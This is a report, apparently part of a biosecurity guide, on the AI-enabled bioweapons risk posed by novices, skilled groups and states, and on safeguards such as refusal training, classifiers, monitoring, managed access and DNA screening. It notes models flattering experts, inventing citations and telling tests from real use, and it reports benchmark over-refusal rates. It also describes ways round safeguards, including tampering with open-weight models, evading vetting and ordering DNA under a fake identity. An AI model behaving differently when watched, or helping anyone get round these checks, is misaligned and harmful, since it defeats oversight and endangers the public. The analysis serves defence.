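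It is easy to overlook that AI could increase the risk by motivating more people to attempt an attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 novices each have a one in 10,000 chance of success, and five skilled groups each have a one in 50 chance. Novices and skilled groups would each produce an average of 0.1 successful attacks. If AI doubled everyone's chances, their contributions would still be equal. But if AI instead made the project look feasible to ten times as many novices, without making any of them more competent, the novices' average would rise to one. An experiment that measures how well people do a task can't detect this effect, because its participants have already agreed to try.

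Circumvention changes some of the earlier calculations. In the opening section's example, a check on materials stopped half of all attempts, whether or not AI aided them, and left a remaining risk of one half. If AI also helped orders pass the check, so that the check stopped only a quarter of aided attempts, the remaining risk would be three quarters. A safeguard that kept the actor from using AI would then be worth more than before, because the check would again stop half of the actor's attempts.

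Novelty matters most for skilled groups and states, which have the expertise to use a new design. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, written after July 2025, judged that designing novel organisms was considerably beyond the best AI systems of the time but perhaps closer than it seemed.

### Thresholds as threat models

AI developers set capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. Each threshold contains a threat model. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2.

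A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain known weapons capable of catastrophic damage and use them. CB-2 concerns novel weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19, and its typical actor is a moderately resourced team with expert backing. OpenAI's "High" level in biology resembles CB-1 because it covers models that help novices create known threats.

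Anthropic's judgements changed during 2026. In February the company thought Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, might have reached the lower threshold, and it was confident the model had not reached the higher one. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on Anthropic's assessments, records that the later Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1. gentic.news reports that Anthropic's published assessment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 places them past CB-1 and short of CB-2, but that the company introduced protective measures for both.

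A designer shouldn't be reassured by a verdict that a threshold has not been crossed. gentic.news argues that gaps in measurement bias verdicts towards "not crossed", and suggests intermediate warning levels.

The two thresholds also miss a skilled group that uses AI to produce a known agent more quickly, because the group has too much expertise for CB-1 and its weapon isn't novel enough for CB-2. A developer could argue that AI adds little because such a group would succeed without it, but would need evidence for that. Saving several months might allow a small group to finish before its money runs out or the police find it.

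The choice of threat model determines what a filter blocks. Anthropic says the standard behind its filters mainly concerns chemical and biological weapons in the hands of actors with modest resources and expertise. In two of the misuse cases discussed below, researchers worked on novel toxins with little interference from the filters. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) explains that this was by design, because the filters were meant to keep novices from known catastrophic weapons. A high catch rate for such a filter is evidence of how well it stops the lone novice, but may be little evidence of how well it stops the other two actors.

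### Evidence on the lone novice

The laboratory trial of 153 people mentioned in the opening section is the most direct evidence on novices. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests.

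Participants had no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and about four in five came from scientific or technical fields, so they resembled the people described in the CB-1 definition. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked alone. They received safety training but no technical instruction. Their five tasks used harmless materials to represent the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

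The main measure was completion of three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the harmless virus. Four participants with AI completed all three (5.2 per cent), compared with five without it (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6.

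The interval is so wide because almost everyone failed. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rate they saw without AI, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is therefore weak evidence that AI made no difference.

Other measures suggested a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. The researchers also pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing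 how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

A designer who uses the 1.4 estimate should include its interval and should not multiply the estimate across tasks. Multiplying it across three tasks would suggest that AI raises success on the whole sequence 2.7 times, whereas the researchers' model estimated 1.32. People who succeed at one task are probably more likely to succeed at the next, with or without AI.

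Some features of the trial made the work easier than it would be for a real attacker. The laboratory was fully equipped, and participants didn't have to buy materials or join the tasks into one project. Other features made it harder, including the eight-week limit and a ban on studying at home. Five people completed the core tasks with only the internet, which is concerning because it means the baseline success rate for people who are given a laboratory is above zero.

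Above all, the trial tested models from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against using its results as a worst-case estimate, because models, tools and users' skill are all improving.

AI has looked more helpful in tests on paper. In a trial that Anthropic describes, participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with Claude Opus 4 scored 63 per cent on the graders' scale, about 2.5 times the 25 per cent scored by people with only the internet. Anthropic had set its level of concern at 2.8 times. Every plan still contained critical failures, and a score 2.5 times as high doesn't mean an attack is 2.5 times as likely to succeed. The same caution applies to the 2026 study of digital tasks mentioned earlier.

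Several things could explain why the benefit is smaller at the bench. In the laboratory trial, models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and materials for the DNA-assembly task, and novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. Both groups also rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, possibly because people learn manual technique better by watching it than by reading about it. If so, better text answers would help novices less than benchmark scores suggest, although models that can watch and correct a user's work might change that.

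Anthropic reserves its costly uplift trials for models below the frontier, to decide whether they need the stronger safeguards, and it had run no such planning trial on Opus 4.6. This makes sense for a company that will protect its best model anyway, but it leaves portfolio designers without a measured uplift for the models that matter most.

### Evidence on skilled groups and states

Studies of experts have produced different results from studies of novices. In one of Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6, specialists with doctorates worked out a protocol for a difficult virology task. Their protocols contained an average of 5.6 critical failures, and Anthropic had decided in advance that 1.8 or more would rule out the level of danger it was testing for. Experts who questioned the model about weapon design over two days found it useful for covering a lot of material quickly, but they also found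 that it invented citations, flattered them and had trouble telling good ideas from implausible ones.

By September, Anthropic was less confident. It wrote that its 2025 models clearly could not give sophisticated users meaningful help with dangerous research, but that it could no longer offer the same assurance about its current models. Anthropic was expressing uncertainty, not reporting a measurement, but its statement strengthens the case for treating the skilled small group as a realistic threat model.

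The same publication described five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support the development of biological weapons. Three involved research on dangerous viruses and two involved toxins. The researchers were in regions where Anthropic does not offer its service, and several had links to state institutions or state-funded programmes. Anthropic does not claim that any of the researchers intended harm.

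The amount of help users received varied. Anthropic's filters confined one researcher studying avian influenza to the company's weakest models, and Anthropic judged the assistance to be mostly clerical. This displacement to a less capable model reduced the help the researcher received, even though the work continued. In another case, a user with a much stronger model took about an hour to draft an entire grant application for work on the virus family that includes smallpox.

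Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The company sees its cases as evidence that state-linked researchers want to use American models for dual-use work, but not as evidence of an imminent threat.

These cases make the state programme harder to dismiss, but they can't show how common each type of actor is. A search aimed at state institutions will mostly find people who work for them. A novice whose request was blocked, or who used an open-weight model, wouldn't appear in the results. Anthropic also chose which cases to publish. Other companies would need to release comparable data before anyone could estimate a rate.

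### How large is the risk?

Specialists draw very different conclusions from much of the same evidence. In War on the Rocks, a researcher in AI-assisted bioengineering describes two extremes and argues for a position between them.

Sceptics hold that designing a virus is so hard that AI will add nothing to what the best human experts can do. They also think that no attacker, not even a state, could realistically assemble the top-level expertise needed. The article describes some biologists who know both AI and the design of synthetic viruses as dismissive, among them Claus Wilke and David Bellamy. The laboratory trial gives sceptics some support, since nearly all the novices failed even with a laboratory provided.

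The middle position is that AI already beats experts at certain design tasks and could help moderately skilled people alter existing viruses, but probably cannot invent a virus from nothing. When a team at Stanford used a model to design viruses that infect bacteria, about 5 per cent of the designs were viable, and all of those were at least 92 per cent identical to a known virus. Turning the designs into working viruses also took a lot of manual work. The article that takes this position concludes that the most important defences are preparing for pandemics of known viruses and checking synthetic DNA.

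Much of the case for greater alarm rests on how fast AI capabilities are growing. The benchmark scores mentioned in the opening section come from an index kept by SecureBio, and they are rising even though some newer models lose points by refusing more questions. SecureBio expects dangerous capability to emerge gradually, with no single clear threshold, so it argues that governments should build their systems for testing and access control in advance. A more extreme version of the case, which War on the Rocks rejects, is that an AI more intelligent than any human will invent a virus capable of destroying civilisation.

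A reader of SecureBio's article asked how a higher index would prove that a non-expert had become more dangerous in a real laboratory. The models in the laboratory trial already outperformed experts on some biology benchmarks, yet they had no clear effect on how many novices finished. Rising scores are a reason to repeat the trial with current models, but they can't replace it.

The sceptics' argument also has a weakness, because the need for laboratory skills protects against some actors much more than others. A War on the Rocks article estimates that tens of thousands of workers have the necessary skills. Lacking them is a serious obstacle for a lone novice, but much less of one for a group that includes one of those workers. Better design tools also help such a group more than they help the novice. For proteins designed to bind to a target, the article puts the success rate at one in 1,000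 in 2022 and about one in two in 2025, so a team now needs to test far fewer designs to find one that works. Designing a dangerous virus is a different and harder problem, but a similar improvement there would reduce the staff and money needed.

Part of the disagreement is about timing. Guerra, who led RAND's work on extreme pandemics, told Axios (*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026) that AI's abilities in biology were advancing very fast but had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds. Someone who agrees with the sceptics about today's models may still want to start now on safeguards that take years to build.

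The middle reading fits the published evidence best, but the evidence on novices is more than a year old, and there were too few successes to support the article's claim that language models made no difference to overall success. A designer could reasonably assume a modest uplift for the novice, with a wide range, and a larger, less certain one for the skilled group. Safeguards on any one company's model probably make little difference to the state programme, because the state has so many alternatives.

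### How many threat models to keep

Three to five threat models are usually enough. Each needs its own pass rates, correlations and estimates of uplift, and a team that tries to maintain 20 models will end up guessing most of these values. Anthropic gives a similar reason for concentrating on a few threats. It looks for threats with high potential damage and high likelihood, a clear role for AI, and consistency with the historical record. It also considers whether there would be early warning and whether work on one threat would help with others.

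A useful test for adding a threat model is whether it would change the ranking of any safeguards. Two novices who would take the same steps can share a model even if their political motives differ. The insider discussed in the previous section needs some different figures, but the designer could treat that person as a variant of the skilled small group and change only those figures.

The historical test needs some care, since it would rule out anything that has never happened. Anthropic keeps the novel-weapons threat on its list because the possible damage is so large, even though it calls the full sequence of events highly unlikely and the threat model inherently uncertain.

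The same reasoning applies to any threat model that the team doubts. Removing it gives it a weight of zero, which is a stronger claim than most doubters would defend. If the team thinks a doubted threat has a one in 50 chance of being real, and that it would then cause 100 times the expected harm of a well-established one, the doubted threat still contributes twice as much expected harm after the discount for doubt.

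This argument can be abused, because anyone can make a far-fetched threat dominate the total by imagining enough deaths. The team should write down why it doubts the model and what evidence would raise or lower the model's weight. It should also work out its preferred portfolio with and without the doubted model. If a safeguard is in the portfolio only because of that model, the team should tell the people paying for it.

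## Safeguards on AI models and biological tools

An AI developer can try to stop misuse by keeping dangerous material out of the training data, training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering the model's inputs and outputs, monitoring account activity over time, and deciding who gets an account. Companies publish more about which of these safeguards they use than about how well the safeguards work. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a June 2026 report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), concludes that there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards are effective or to compare them across models.

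Companies report their own conclusions in the system cards they publish with new models. In the card for Claude Opus 4.8, for example, Anthropic concludes that catastrophic risk from the model remains low given its current safeguards. This conclusion covers all the safeguards together, but a portfolio designer needs to know what each one contributes and against whom.

### Keeping hazardous material out of the training data

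Before training a language model, developers use keyword searches and classifiers (models that sort text into categories) to find and discard documents on subjects such as weaponisation. The main advantage over refusal training is that an attacker gains little by rewording a question, because the model hasn't learned the answer. Filtering also still works after the model's weights are released, at least until someone retrains the model.

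Even after a developer excludes material from the training data, the model may infer it, and a chatbot that can search the web may find it when a user asks. Exclusion therefore works best with a filter on the model's answers.

Developers can also try to remove knowledge from a model after training, which avoids retraining it from scratch. The Frontier Model Forum warns that this "unlearning" may be reversible with relatively modest effort. It also lists an experimental idea called false learning, in which the developer trains the model on plausible but wrong instructions to mislead attackers. The false material could also mislead honest researchers and make the model less reliable in unexpected ways.

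Exclusion mainly hinders lone novices, who depend on the model to find and explain a method. It hinders skilled groups less because they can read the scientific literature, and states less because they have their own specialists. The best measurements of exclusion's effect on a model come from protein models, not chatbots, and are covered below with the other evidence on biological tools.

### Trained refusal, and its cost to honest users

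Developers teach a model to refuse by first training it on sample conversations, some of which show it declining to help with a weapon. People, or another AI model using written principles, then compare pairs of answers, and further training rewards the kind of answer they choose.

The most detailed independent test of the results uses SecureBio's BioTIER benchmark. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (*BioTIER*, 2026) ran each of 542 prompts ten times on each of 52 models from ten developers. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote the prompts. AI firms paid some of the development costs but had no part in writing the prompts or analysing the results.

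Models should refuse 398 of the prompts when the user is a member of the public. Of these, 249 concern topics that could contribute to a catastrophe, and 149 concern dual-use methods that a verified researcher might need. Models should answer the other 144, which cover ordinary biology and harmless questions about sensitive subjects. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | High-risk prompts refused, first run | High-risk prompts refused, July 2026 | Harmless prompts refused, first run |
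|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | Not repeated | 23.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.5% | Not repeated | 21.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% | 11–14% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% | 2–5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% | About 2% or less |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% | About 2% or less |
| GPT-oss 120B (open-weight) | 47.1% | Not repeated | About 2% or less |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (open-weight) | 5.6% | Not repeated | About 2% or less |

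The strictest models also refuse harmless prompts most often. Claude Sonnet 4.6 declined about 34 of the 144 harmless prompts. Most of its false refusals were on themes that the benchmark's designers had placed close to the boundary, so a biologist would probably encounter fewer of them in ordinary work. Opus 4.8 refused nearly as many high-risk prompts as Sonnet 4.6 with roughly half the false refusals, which suggests that developers can reduce false refusals without giving up much protection.

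A low score on the high-risk prompts isn't always a failure, because a developer may have decided to answer dual-use questions. A model that refused every catastrophic prompt and answered every dual-use one would score 62.6 per cent. GPT-5.5 scored lower in July, so it must have answered at least about 40 of the 249 catastrophic prompts in an average run. OpenAI classes GPT-5.5 as having "High" capability in biology, the level at which it applies extra safeguards. The company may draw the line differently from Marshall and colleagues, but a designer should ask where it draws it.

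The scores also changed quickly. When Marshall and colleagues repeated the test on four models within weeks, using identical prompts and grading, three models' scores had changed by 12 points or more. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score went from well below GPT-5.5's to well above it. Every refusal rate in a portfolio assessment therefore needs a date, and anyone who relies on one when designing a portfolio should arrange to repeat the test.

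Models from different companies also tend to wrongly answer the same prompts. A single theme, which Marshall and colleagues do not name for safety reasons, accounted for 42 to 45 per cent of the high-risk prompts that the four best models wrongly answered. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt in it. Software engineers found similar correlated failures in separately written programs. A company that used a rival's model to double-check its own would probably fail to catch prompts on that theme. Grok's models were a partial exception, since they refused a somewhat different set of prompts from other models with similar scores.

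BioTIER comes closest to measuring what happens when a novice asks a direct question. It uses single questions and does not cover the long conversations, other languages or deliberate evasion that a more determined user might try. It also records whether a model gave a substantive answer, but not whether the answer was correct or useful. Results from any such test need caution because, as Bengio and colleagues report, models increasingly distinguish between tests and real use.

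On a few hosted models, trained refusal is therefore a good obstacle to a lone novice. It is less effective against a skilled group, whose questions look like those of other scientists, and it hardly affects a state that can train or modify its own model.

### Classifiers on inputs and outputs

A safeguard classifier is a separate, usually smaller model that estimates whether requests, answers or both contain harmful material. By July 2025, every member of the Frontier Model Forum had included automated monitoring of this kind in its published safety framework. Classifiers make up for a weakness of trained refusal, because wording that gets the main model to answer still has to get past a separate check.

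BioTIER counts a refusal whether it comes from the model or from a filter around it, so most of its scores don't distinguish the two. Gemini 3.1 Pro is an exception. None of its refusals came from the filter in the May run, but almost all of them did by July. Over that period, its refusal rate on high-risk prompts rose by 28 points, while its answer rate on harmless prompts changed by at most about two.

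If the filter caused the whole change, it stopped about half of the high-risk prompts that had previously got through (28 of 54.5 points). This is a useful estimate of what an added layer achieves in practice, but Google may also have changed the model.

The launch of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 shows how much a classifier's boundary matters. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because its tests showed that the model could significantly help a malicious actor. Anthropic knew this would frustrate honest biologists, but refining the filter first would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months.

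In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from outside experts and retrained the classifier. In the company's own tests, about 85 per cent fewer biology requests triggered it. Patients asking about laboratory results and students learning biology should notice the difference most.

The 85 per cent figure measures only the benefit to users. A classifier can also trigger less often because it misses more harmful requests. Anthropic says it verified that the new version still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but the announcement gives no miss rate. GovAI recommends that companies report false alarms on harmless prompts together with how easily people can bypass the safeguards. This would let outsiders check whether a change that helps users also weakens protection.

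When the classifier triggers, the system passes the request to Claude Opus 5, a less capable model, instead of refusing it. Honest users still get an answer, but an attacker may get one too. The classifier's value therefore depends on how much less Opus 5 helps an attacker than the more capable model would. This difference will shrink if Anthropic improves Opus 5 without strengthening its safeguards.

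Fable 5's classifier still triggers on virology, toxicology and molecular design, including professional research. Unlike the novice-focused filters described in the previous section, it should also hinder a small skilled group, at least on this model. This breadth also makes Fable 5 unsuitable for professional biology and drug development, which is why access programmes for researchers are important.

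A classifier also has to run wherever people can use the model. Anthropic's contractor chats, for example, went unfiltered for eleven months. GovAI recommends that companies assess their safeguards separately for each major way they offer a model, because the same model may have different protections on different platforms.

### Monitoring accounts

Some misuse is visible only over time. A single question about a laboratory method may be innocent, but a month of questions from the same account shows what the user is trying to do. Account monitoring combines automated searches with human review to find such patterns. The company can then question the user, restrict the account or close it.

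How well monitoring works depends on how much help the actor needs. Suppose, for illustration, that monitoring has a one in 20 chance of detecting misuse in any session. A novice who needs 40 sessions has an 87 per cent chance of being detected, while a skilled group that needs only five has a 23 per cent chance. These figures assume that the chance of detection in each session is independent of the others. If a convincing cover story leads reviewers to overlook every session, the true chances are lower, especially for the skilled group.

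Anthropic's cases of state-linked researchers, described in the previous section, show that monitoring can find professional users. Nobody can calculate a detection rate from those cases without knowing how many similar users the company missed.

Monitoring also needs records. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a planned system that will store business customers' data in cloud infrastructure the customers control. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.1 with zero data retention. This makes commercial sense, since a drug company may not want another firm to hold its research. But without a record of a customer's conversations, Anthropic can't review them if something later seems wrong. A designer should find out which accounts have such terms and who is responsible for monitoring those accounts.

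### Managed access for researchers

Managed access means checking users' identity and purpose before giving them sensitive tools or data. It lets an AI company keep strict filters for the public and relax them for scientists. Marshall and colleagues recommend a version with three levels. The model would refuse nearly everyone on catastrophic topics, answer questions about dual-use methods from verified researchers under institutional oversight, and answer anyone's questions about the rest.

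OpenAI and Anthropic both began to put this into practice in 2026. OpenAI launched a specialised biology model in April for approved business customers in the United States, and opened it in September to eligible organisations worldwide (*Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026). To qualify, an organisation must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and restrict the model to approved users in a secure environment. The organisation therefore does some of the checking of individual users.

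OpenAI also has a separate tier for its general models. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires applicants to describe their organisation and what they plan to do. OpenAI offers this access partly because its safeguards affect honest users, and it acknowledges in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that they cause "high friction" for some researchers.

Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* says that the Fable models will continue to block professional biology, and that the company has enrolled the first participants in a programme, developed with the US government, for using its more powerful Mythos models. The latest Mythos model, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, is available only to vetted organisations.

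None of these announcements shows how often vetting would detect a malicious applicant, and an access programme can increase misuse even if vetting detects most of them. Suppose that 100 skilled malicious groups each try once to get help from a hosted model whose standard filters miss 5 per cent of such attempts. Without an access programme, five attempts get through on average. Now suppose the company opens a programme whose looser filters miss 80 per cent. Twenty of the groups apply, and vetting rejects 18, who return to the standard service. On average, 1.6 attempts get through from the two groups admitted and 4.9 from the other 98, for a total of 6.5, compared with five before the programme.

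If vetting rejected only half of the applicants, the total would be 12.5. Closer monitoring of vetted users can offset part of the increase. In the original example, if it stopped half of the attempts by the two admitted groups, the total would fall from 6.5 to 5.7. GovAI recommends this kind of oversight whenever a company relaxes restrictions for researchers. The example understates the danger if vetted users also get a more capable model, because attackers would then get more help from each successful attempt.

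Managed access is a serious obstacle to a lone novice, who has no laboratory or institution to vouch for them, but less of an obstacle to a skilled group with a member in a genuine research post. Marshall and colleagues point to shared credentials, false identities, and the difficulty of verifying someone's intent even after confirming their identity. A state can apply for access through a respectable institute. Companies can block whole countries, but Anthropic's cases show that some users get around such blocks.

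### Open-weight models

The safeguards described so far work best on a model that stays on its developer's servers. RAND reported in 2026 that removing the safeguards from capable open-weight models was easy and cheap enough for many capable actors. The refusal rates of open-weight models in BioTIER, which are already low, therefore apply only when nobody has tampered with the models.

Attackers can also use open-weight models when a hosted model refuses their requests. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 high-risk prompts in BioTIER. Adding five more models raised the total only to 388, so an attacker would gain little by searching further for a permissive model. But the attacker might still lack a permissive model good enough to give useful answers.

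The four-month lead of hosted models mentioned in the opening section comes from a May 2026 estimate by the research group Epoch AI, and Marshall and colleagues cite that estimate. It refers to general capability, and the lead in biology could be larger or smaller. If the lead in biology is similar, a perfect safeguard on every hosted model would delay a patient and competent attacker by about four months.

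The delay may already be over in some cases. Claude Opus 4.6 may have reached CB-1, the lower of Anthropic's two thresholds, by February 2026. With a four-month lag, open-weight models would have matched its general capability by about June. This is a rough projection, but a designer shouldn't assume that only hosted models with safeguards have dangerous capabilities.

Four months can still be useful because they give governments and suppliers time to test the new capability, improve checks on materials and prepare for outbreaks. Safeguards on hosted models also still stop people who can't or won't switch to an open-weight model. The lone novice is more likely than the other actors to be in this group, although easier software and ready-made altered models would reduce the difference.

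Tamper-resistant training would be the ideal solution. It aims to produce a model that stays safe even when someone with the weights tries to retrain it. Guerra, who leads RAND's work in this area, says that some research has been done but that it is unclear whether anyone will ever succeed. She adds that closed models can also be tampered with, and that open-weight models support research and let organisations work without depending on another company. For now, a designer should assume that tamper resistance gives no protection against a skilled group or a state, and rely on measures that don't depend on the model.

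### Biological AI tools

Refusal training and automated monitoring are still only theoretical for biological tools, so the practical safeguards are choosing what data to train a tool on, who can use it and whether to release its weights. Only about 11 of the 375 tools in the survey mentioned in the opening section had any safeguard.

Many of the other biological tools may not need safeguards. RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, built the Global Risk Index to identify those that do. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that the index rated 13 of 57 leading tools "Red" (high concern) and 15 "Amber" (needing individual assessment). Several of the Red tools can perform functions such as predicting mutations that might help a pandemic pathogen escape immunity. The other 29 tools, about half, fell into neither group.

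The index covers the tools available at one point in time, and new ones appear constantly. RAND is building an observatory to track them, with a public summary and more detailed results for trusted governments. It also plans a calculator that developers can use to assess their own tools and find suitable safeguards. The calculator won't certify that a tool is safe, and it will help only developers who choose to use it.

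Rating tools by what they can do, as the index does, takes more work than regulating any tool that took more than a certain amount of computing power to train, but a computing threshold can miss tools with more potential for harm. A US executive order from 2023, since rescinded, set such a threshold for reporting biological models at 10²³ operations. *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (Rivera, 2025) illustrates the problem with two tools. AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures, took 1.38 × 10²³ operations to train and exceeded the threshold. RFdiffusion, which designs entirely new proteins and may have more potential for harm, fell below it at 2.14 × 10²⁰, about 645 times fewer.

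#### Managed access to tools

Rivera, who wrote the paper at the Engineering Biology Research Consortium in the United States, argues against moving current tools onto servers to control who uses them. Few academic groups could afford the hosting, and users of a hosted tool can't retrain it on their own data or connect it freely to other software, which are among the main things researchers want to do.

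Restrictions can also lead others to build a replacement. When Google DeepMind published AlphaFold 3 without its code and limited users to ten submissions a day, researchers protested that they couldn't evaluate it properly and that others would waste effort reproducing it. Researchers had already produced OpenFold, an open version of AlphaFold 2. If researchers did the same with a dangerous tool, access controls would delay attackers only until the open version appeared.

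Rivera's strongest point is that nobody had clearly defined which capabilities of biological tools were dangerous enough to justify these burdens. The index partly addresses this. Controls on 13 tools would affect far fewer researchers than controls on hundreds, and government laboratories could host the tools for academics, as Rivera proposes for riskier future models. However, eight of the 13 are already fully open, and no access programme can recall the existing copies. Managed access is therefore most useful for the next generation of high-risk tools, if developers and funders decide on it before release.

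When an AI agent runs a biological tool, the hosted language model behind the agent can refuse or report a request even if the tool has no safeguards. This may stop a novice who can't operate the tool alone, but it won't stop an expert who runs the tool directly.

#### Excluding and controlling data

Developers of two well-known tools have left hazardous data out of their training data. Evo's developers, whose model learns from DNA sequences, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes humans, other animals and plants. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, excluded sequences resembling proteins of potential concern and removed the model's ability to follow prompts about viruses and toxins.

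Rivera reports that neither model's general performance suffered significantly. As intended, ESM3-open became much worse at predicting the fitness of viruses than a comparable model trained on unfiltered data. Vaccine researchers who want to anticipate new variants lose the same ability, so the filtering also hinders a narrow area of science.

The protection didn't last in Evo's case. Soon after its makers released the weights, other researchers trained the model further on the kind of viral data it had lacked. Rivera concludes that data exclusion works only in combination with control of the weights. Controlling the data could also help, because restoring a missing ability requires data. Exclusion and data control are therefore complementary, since excluding data from an open model has little effect if anyone can download the same data for free.

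An international group of more than 100 scientists has called for tighter limits on sensitive biological data used to train AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). Rivera supports limits if they apply only to the riskiest data, and suggests copying All of Us, a US programme that holds people's genetic and medical records. Its users accept a code of conduct and pass a test once, and can then start new projects without reapplying. Their institutions take responsibility for what they do.

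Data control can't do much about material that is already public, and it would favour wealthy laboratories that can generate their own. It is most useful for data from new experiments that link viral sequences to how a virus behaves. A skilled small group would struggle to produce such data, but a state programme could.

### Which actor each safeguard hinders

The ratings below are judgements, since nobody has measured most of these effects. They apply to hosted language models, except in the two rows on biological tools.

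| Safeguard | Lone novice | Skilled small group | State programme | What it needs from other safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous data left out of a language model | Moderate | Weak, because the group can use the literature | Negligible | Filters on answers if the model can search the web |
| Trained refusal | Strong on the best-guarded models, weak on many others | Weak | Negligible | Classifiers, and similar refusals on rival models |
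| Classifiers | Strong where they run on every service | Moderate if they cover dual-use research, otherwise weak | Weak | Monitoring for patterns across conversations |
| Account monitoring | Moderate to strong, because the novice needs many sessions | Moderate | Weak, though it may reveal what a state is working on | Stored records, verified identities and staff who can close accounts |
| Managed access to models | Strong | Moderate, and weak against an insider | Weak | Closer monitoring of vetted users, and strict filters for everyone else |
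| Managed access to biological tools | Moderate, mainly when an AI agent would run the tool | Moderate for new tools, none for those already open | Negligible | Control of the weights, and of data that others could use to build a copy |
| Hazardous data left out of biological tools | Weak, because few novices could use the missing ability | Moderate until someone retrains the tool | Negligible | Control of the weights and of the excluded data |

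## Safeguards on materials, detection and response

Checks on materials, disease surveillance and medical response can still work against people who avoid the AI safeguards in the previous section.

Among materials, synthetic DNA gets the most attention because it can reveal what the buyer is making. War on the Rocks points out that virologists' other supplies, such as cells and enzymes, are also used in routine medical and industrial work. An inspector who saw only invoices for those supplies couldn't tell which virus a laboratory was growing.

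### Two checks on an order

Synthesis screening combines a check on the sequence with a check on the customer. Software compares the ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens, toxins and regulated genes, and flags close matches for review. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* explains that the software can compare the encoded protein as well as the DNA itself, since different DNA sequences can encode the same protein. The supplier also checks who is ordering, whether their institution is legitimate and whether the stated purpose is plausible.

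Even a perfect sequence check would leave suppliers with some orders that they could settle only by checking the customer. SecureDNA, a Swiss foundation, offers suppliers a free, automated screening system. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this system on more than 150,000 genes and shorter pieces of DNA that suppliers in the United States, Europe and China had made for customers. The system would have denied 0.27 per cent of them, or roughly 400. Of those, 30 were false alarms, about one in 5,000 of everything screened. The rest matched controlled viruses, toxins or similar hazards, but most of the buyers were presumably honest scientists.

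The low rate of false alarms saves reviewers' time, but the test is weaker evidence of how rarely the system misses controlled sequences. Although it caught every one in the collection, ordinary customers had no reason to disguise their orders, and SecureDNA's own developers ran the test.

SecureDNA can also automate part of the customer check. A laboratory's biosafety officer approves the agents the laboratory may work with and issues an electronic certificate. A researcher attaches the certificate to an order and confirms their identity with a physical key or a code from an app. The system then notifies the head of the laboratory, the biosafety officer and the institution's lawyers. This notice could help against an insider, whose identity and approval are genuine, if one of these people reads it and asks why the laboratory needs the DNA.

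Most customer checks are less systematic. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that official criteria for a legitimate customer are often qualitative and open to interpretation. It also cites a test of both checks in which researchers ordered DNA in the name of a fictitious organisation that had no laboratory, and 36 of 38 suppliers shipped it. The 36 included 12 of the 13 suppliers that belonged to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose members promise to screen.

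Together, the shipments contained enough material to reconstruct a virus that caused a past pandemic, but no supplier knew what the others were sending. SecureDNA can keep an encrypted log of the controlled sequences it finds at each supplier, which lets it detect when related pieces accumulate. The log does little until most suppliers take part, so their participation is complementary in the sense used earlier.

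Regular testing would show whether the sequence check is improving. Since August 2025, the US standards agency NIST has supported monthly tests in which suppliers label 1,000 sequences. Of these, 200 should raise a flag, 200 should not, and 600 are ungraded. A supplier that flags all 200 hazardous sequences could still have a true miss rate of up to about 1.5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The tests also can't show what a supplier does after it flags a sequence.

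### AI-redesigned proteins

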